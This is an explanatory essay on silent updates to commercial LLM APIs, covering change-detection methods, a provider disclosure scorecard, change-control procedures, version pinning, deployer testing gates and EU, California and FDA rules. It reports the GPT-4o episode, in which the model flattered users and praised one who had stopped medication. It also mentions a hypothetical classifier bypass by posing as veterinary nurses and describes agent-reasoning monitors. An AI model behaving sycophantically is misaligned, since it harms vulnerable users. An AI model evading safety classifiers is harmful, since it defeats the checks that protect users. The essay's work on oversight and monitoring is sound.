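*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a monitoring method cheap enough to run every hour. It sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the method averages them over repeated requests and looks for a shift in the averages. In laboratory tests it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the test from Gao and colleagues.

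Researchers followed 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of these affected open-weight models, whose users might reasonably expect more stability because the weights are public. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change, which is some evidence that its snapshots stay fixed. The researchers asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

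Some of these 37 changes may not have been silent updates. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, and one of the suspected changes was probably only a superficial change in how the service turned tokens into text. The count may also be too low, since the researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

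Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that last restriction in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for short prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At a temperature of zero, such a prompt might produce "A" half the time and "B" the other half. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model produces only "A". Three replies to one of these prompts will all agree a quarter of the time even if the model hasn't changed, so the researchers use five prompts. The chance that all five give a false alarm is then about 1 in 1,000.

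The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the best earlier text-only method. In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, eight showed a lasting change. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes, on 29 January 2026, when the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. A change the method detects may therefore be one the provider has disclosed. The trial covered only endpoints where the researchers had found a suitable prompt, so eight in 53 can't be taken as a rate for the whole market.

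All these methods detect a change only after the new version is live. A deployer can use them to decide when to repeat its own tests, but they cannot replace a review before the change.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall designed their Scorecard to find out whether providers tell anyone about their changes. They graded nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. One rater answered 29 questions about each company, using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. The questions cover version names, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, the retirement of old models, the link between safety evaluations and served models, reproducibility, and support for outside monitoring. The study also graded seven hosts, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI, which serve other developers'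 models, on four separate questions.

The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. The totals combine quite different things, such as the notice a provider gives before retiring a model and the availability of a random seed, so the individual answers are more useful.

| What the provider offers | Providers |
|---|---|
| Version identifiers in its API | 9 of 9 |
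| A changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical results from safety evaluations | 7 of 9 |
| A documented snapshot that deployers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A map from aliases to current snapshots | 2 of 9 |
| Release notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to verify that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

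Most providers publish a good deal of safety information but little that links it to the model a customer is using. OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5 (a report on the model's testing) gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not say which of the API's dated snapshots produced them. Anthropic comes closest to providing this link. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 says that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, although some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions.

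DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat moved to a new release about every two months. At one point DeepSeek upgraded both deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder, a separate name for its coding model, to a model called V2.5, keeping both names so that existing software would go on working. A deployer that had tested deepseek-chat in May 2024 could have kept using that name after its test results no longer described the model it received. Chatbot users have less information than readers of DeepSeek's changelog, because none of the seven providers that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which snapshot the chatbot is using.

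Six of the hosts scored three out of four, and Fireworks scored two. Only Together AI states the numerical precision at which it runs each model, which would let users see if it had quantized the weights. Replicate identifies each version by a content hash, a code computed from the model's files, and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall reasonably infer that other companies could do the same. Replicate's users still have to trust that the company is running the version the hash identifies.

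The scores are one person's judgement. A co-author later checked that the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. Meta's low total may partly reflect the limited access to its API during the study. The Scorecard measures how much a deployer or regulator could find out from public information, which is what the disclosure rules that Abraham and Bucknall propose would address. It does not measure harm or how often models change, so a provider could score well and still change its models every week.

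The terms of six of the nine providers may also hinder outside checks. They restrict benchmarking either explicitly, as Cohere's do, or through clauses against building competing products that a provider could interpret as covering it. Technical limits can have a similar effect. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. The log-probability method needs only one token, so the new minimum made it more expensive to use on OpenRouter. Chauvin and colleagues do not report OpenAI's reason.

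## Change control for models: procedures, versioning, rules and objections

The plant duties translate into a fairly short procedure for an AI provider. Suppose a provider runs a safety classifier that screens requests for dangerous medical information, and its staff find that people get round it by posing as veterinary nurses. Engineers retrain the classifier to catch them. The same classifier stands in front of the pharmacy's chatbot, which receives questions about doses all day. The procedure might run as follows:

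1. An engineer records the reason for the change, including the evidence of the attack and what the new classifier should block that the old one lets through.
2. Staff list the ways the change could cause harm before they see any test results. The classifier might block ordinary questions about medicines, accounts of abuse, or harmless messages in a language it handles badly. Staff test for each of these with the model and system prompts that will run alongside the classifier, because changes that look harmless alone can do damage together, as OpenAI thinks happened with GPT-4o.
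3. One named person approves or refuses the change. That person should not also be responsible for shipping it on time.
4. The team sets a rollback condition in advance, such as a doubling of the share of medical questions blocked in an hour, and keeps the old classifier ready to run.
5. The provider tells deployers the date, the new version number and the kinds of request affected, early enough for them to test.
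6. Staff update the changelog and the system card, and mark any published safety results that no longer describe the service.

The person approving the change may have to weigh stopping more dangerous requests against blocking more harmless ones. Suppose the service receives a million requests a day, of which 200 are dangerous. The old classifier catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest, while the new one catches 95% and wrongly blocks 0.3%. The change would stop 30 more dangerous requests a day and block about 2,000 more harmless ones. That may be worth it, but if most of the 2,000 come from pharmacies and crisis services, the approver might reasonably send the classifier back.

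### Emergencies and attackers

The attack continues while all this happens, so a provider needs an emergency route like the one some plants have, with an on-call reviewer who can refuse the change and a small set of harmless medical questions to test the new version on first. The emergency version could expire after three days unless it has passed the full review by then. This might delay a fix by an hour, which is tolerable for most faults.

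Notice can also help attackers, since announcing a better classifier reveals that the old one has a weakness. But the provider can tell deployers what they need to know, which is what will stop working, without telling attackers what works now. On the day of the change, it can say that the classifier will block more questions about doses and leave out the veterinary-nurse trick. It should still log the change at once and set a date for publishing the rest, so that security doesn't become an excuse for never disclosing anything.

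### Can a model update be a replacement in kind?

The exemption for replacements in kind depends on a complete specification, which models lack. OpenAI's Model Spec sets no measurable limit on sycophancy for updates, and it can't cover every request.

Replicate's content hashes offer a strict version of the exemption. A matching hash means the files are the same, so the provider can restart the model or move it to an identical machine without a new review. Abraham and Bucknall found no other provider or host in their sample with an equivalent. A hash of the model's files doesn't cover a classifier or system prompt stored elsewhere, so the provider would have to hash those too. Identical files can also produce different output on different hardware, so moving to a new type of chip would need at least a comparison test.

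It seems safer to treat every update except an identical copy as a change, and to vary the amount of review, than to adopt a looser exemption. Such an exemption would let a provider publish a set of tests with limits and treat any update within them as a replacement in kind. It would suit quantization, which often barely changes benchmark scores, but the April 2025 version of GPT-4o might also have qualified because it did well on OpenAI's offline tests.

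The Future Society, a think tank, proposes a scale of this kind in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*. Updates that add capabilities, features or platforms would get a comprehensive risk assessment, minor performance improvements would get a simplified one or none, and developers would be encouraged to make safety improvements. The think tank examined 143 changelogs from five developers, dated October 2023 to January 2025, and judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, while 4.8% focused on safety and security. The 61.1% is a broad category because it counts expanded deployment as a possible source of risk.

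The weak point of this scale is that providers must sort updates before reviewing them. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be subtle, so it would probably have chosen the lighter assessment. The revised classifier is a safety improvement, but it could cut off people who need help. A provider should therefore do a brief hazard check before deciding how much further review a change needs.

### What OpenAI promised, and its record since

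After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not", explain the known limitations of incremental updates, and in some cases let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch.

OpenAI has announced many small changes. On 12 May 2025, it disclosed that it had edited GPT-4o's system instructions to help it call the image generator. Its *Model Release Notes* also list a change to GPT-5.2 Instant's personality prompt in January 2026 and an attempt two months later to stop GPT-5.3 Instant from ending its replies with teasers. Before the GPT-4o affair, OpenAI could easily have left changes this small unmentioned.

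The notes have gaps, though. On 6 June 2025, five weeks after making its promises, OpenAI announced that it was rolling back a version of o4-mini it had deployed less than a week earlier, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. The notes contain no entry for the deployment itself. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time in two of ChatGPT's settings and accidentally reduced it in a third, called Extended. The notes first mention this on 4 February, when OpenAI restored the Extended setting. By then, users who had chosen Extended for their hardest questions had been getting less thinking time for 25 days.

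OpenAI has also been inconsistent about disclosing limitations. It listed some for a voice update in June 2025, including occasional dips in audio quality, but its entries for updates to the Instant models in 2026 mostly describe improvements. Two of those updates, in February and May, also applied to the API, but neither entry gives a snapshot identifier, so a deployer could learn that something had changed but not whether its own pinned model was affected.

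The other promises are harder to check. The model release notes up to August 2026 contain no reference to an alpha phase, and a blocked launch would leave no entry. The o4-mini rollback is mildly encouraging, because OpenAI found the fault through its own monitoring and acted on it within a week.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a blogger's response to OpenAI's account, goes further and argues that if the expert testers collectively think something is wrong, they should have a veto until somebody persuades them otherwise. This would have stopped the April update. It might also stop many harmless ones, but a veto that testers can lift once they have an explanation is less restrictive than an outright ban, and it would force somebody to look for the cause of their concern.

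### Live use and rollback

No test set contains everything that millions of people will ask. OpenAI concedes in its account that "our evals won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems. Some people might conclude that long reviews are pointless and that providers should release updates, watch them and reverse them if necessary.

It supports staged release more than skipping review. If a fault would produce 1,000 harmful replies a day in a full release, it would produce about ten in a release to 1% of conversations. That may be enough for the provider to notice, if it is measuring the right thing. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was a kind of staged release, and it failed to catch the model's sycophancy because the users liked being flattered. An opt-in alpha phase has a similar weakness because the volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post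 Mortem* adds that an alpha release is effectively a release for many purposes, so a model that isn't fit for general use shouldn't go to volunteers either.

Defenders of quick updates can point out that reversing a software update is much easier than rebuilding a pipe. This is a good argument for some faults. If an update makes replies too long, a week of long replies does little harm, and an elaborate review would be more trouble than the fault itself.

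But the faulty version of GPT-4o was in use for days before OpenAI finished removing it. The Future Society cites a CNN report of a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were on a spiritual journey. The model replied that it was proud of them. Restoring the old version does nothing for a person who has already acted on a reply like that. Rollback is also a weaker safeguard for agents, AI systems that take actions such as making trades or writing to databases, because restoring the model does not undo those actions.

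### What pinning leaves open

Pinning a model version lets a deployer postpone a change, which is the closest it has to a plant manager's right to refuse one. Pinning normally fixes only the weights, so the provider can still change the prompts, classifiers and routing around them. The provider's content policy can change too, since Abraham and Bucknall found no content policy tied to a particular model version.

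Pinning a model doesn't hold the classifiers around it constant, and these can differ between companies selling the same model. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so a pharmacy that moved from OpenAI's API to Azure could see more refusals with the same GPT-5 snapshot.

Pinning also ends when the provider retires the snapshot. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Cohere retired one of its Command R models in September 2025, and Bedrock kept it for another eleven months. A deployer that needs more time can therefore sometimes keep using a retired model through another host, if it can tolerate different filters and settings. In ChatGPT, OpenAI gave 90 days' notice before retiring o3 and 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5, but conversations that had relied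 on GPT-5.1 continued automatically on newer models after 11 March 2026.

A deployer that stays on an old snapshot until the provider retires it has to take all the accumulated changes at once, when it can no longer refuse them. It may also miss safety improvements in the meantime. Pinning works best when the deployer schedules an upgrade early enough to fix whatever the new version breaks before the old one is retired.

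### Testing by the deployer

Providers can't know what every customer's software depends on, so deployers have to do some of the review themselves. Chishti and colleagues propose that each deployer write a "production contract", a set of measurable rules for how the model must behave in that product. The deployer groups its tests by risk, runs each one several times, and compares the results with the contract. A "compatibility gate" blocks the update if any group falls short, whatever the overall score. The deployer can then adapt its prompts, redesign the workflow or fall back on another model before testing again.

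Chishti and colleagues suggest that, for an assistant that writes code, over 95% of the database code should pass its tests, all structured output should be correctly formatted, and no code should fail a security check. The pharmacy's contract might require every answer about drug interactions to mention speaking to a pharmacist.

A perfect score is a difficult standard for a system whose answers vary. If a model gets the format right 99.5% of the time, its chance of passing all 200 independent tests is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. The gate would reject that model nearly two times in three even if nothing had changed. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and that nobody yet knows how many runs are enough. A deployer could first run the gate repeatedly on the current model version to see how often it raises a false alarm. For failures that must never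 reach a customer, checking each output in live use would be better than demanding a perfect test run.

The gate can block an update only if the old version is still available. When a provider changes a classifier behind a pinned snapshot, the deployer's tests can detect the damage but can't prevent it.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for agents at financial firms. When the provider releases a new version of the model, the firm immediately suspends the agent, discards the record of its normal behaviour and revalidates it from scratch. Revalidating the riskiest agents includes attacking them with malicious instructions, collecting at least 500 samples of their reasoning, and having people read at least a tenth of those samples. The firm may not waive the rule for agents in the top two of its three risk tiers.

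The firm learns of a new version by regularly querying the provider's API, so a silent update would not trigger the suspension. Narayanan and Nagaraj's second safeguard might catch one. Software converts each record of the agent's reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the average of the latest 100 with the average of the approved set. A moderate shift sends the agent to a human reviewer, while a large or persistent one takes it out of service. The researchers tested this on 17 simulated agents, using artificial vectors and no language model. The monitor flagged all seven agents whose vectors they had shifted and none of the other ten. However, the shift was large, so the result is little evidence that the monitor would catch subtle changes in a real model.

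Suspending an agent works when its task can wait or staff can take over. It works less well for fraud detection, because a suspended agent catches no fraud. If a firm runs all its agents on one model, a single release could stop them all. If the provider keeps the old snapshot available, the firm can avoid suspending its agents by running them on that snapshot until the new one passes testing.

Narayanan and Nagaraj also treat any edit to an agent's system prompt as a change that needs validation. In their scheme, software hashes the prompt at each use and suspends the agent if the hash differs from the registered one. A similar check at xAI could have caught the unauthorised Grok instruction on its first use, unless the employee could also edit the register.

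### Three triggers for disclosure

Deployers can do more if providers tell them what has changed. Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence.

| Trigger | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks or in refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Full re-evaluation |
| Drift | Replies to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a calibrated limit | Updated documentation |
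| Component | A new system prompt, classifier, routing rule or computing budget | Logged disclosure within a fixed period |

The thresholds are illustrative, and Abraham and Bucknall leave open which behaviours should count and how much they may change. They expect providers to tune their models to the test prompts, and suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders keep secret ones.

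The component trigger looks the most practical of these because it depends on what the provider did rather than on a disputed measurement. It would apply to the revised classifier and to OpenAI's reduction in thinking time. It is less clear which trigger the GPT-4o update would have tripped. If it had tripped only the drift trigger, OpenAI would have had to update its documentation but not re-evaluate the model, which seems too little for a change that encouraged people in their delusions. A sensible amendment would require a hazard review whenever drift exceeds the limit.

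### What the law asks

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), an amending regulation postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. Systems already in service by those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, which gives their operators a reason to call changes minor.

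General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, fall under separate rules, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since 2 August 2026. When another company modifies a model, the test in the Commission's guidelines is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, that company becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and its duties then cover only the modification.

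This threshold doesn't apply to the company that made the model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that further development by the original provider belongs to the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. OpenAI could therefore retrain GPT-4o repeatedly without legally creating a new model. It would still have to keep its technical documentation up to date, but that duty doesn't require approval. Compute is also a poor measure of how much behaviour changes, since a new system prompt can change behaviour without using any training compute.

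California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to covering updates. A developer of a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Large developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law sets no threshold for a substantial modification. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what qualifies, so each in effect writes its own definition, but outsiders can at least compare its conduct with that definition. The risk assessments concern disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so they would not cover a chatbot that is merely too agreeable.

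The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more useful approach to frequent updates. A manufacturer of an AI-enabled medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. Other significant changes go through the ordinary process.

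A provider could agree on a plan like this with its deployers. For the safety classifier, the plan might allow weekly retraining as long as the classifier blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless medical questions and the provider logged each version. The version in the example, which blocked 0.3% of harmless requests overall, would probably exceed the limit for medical questions and need individual approval. Most updates would go out without delay, and deployers would know beforehand how much the classifier's behavior could change.
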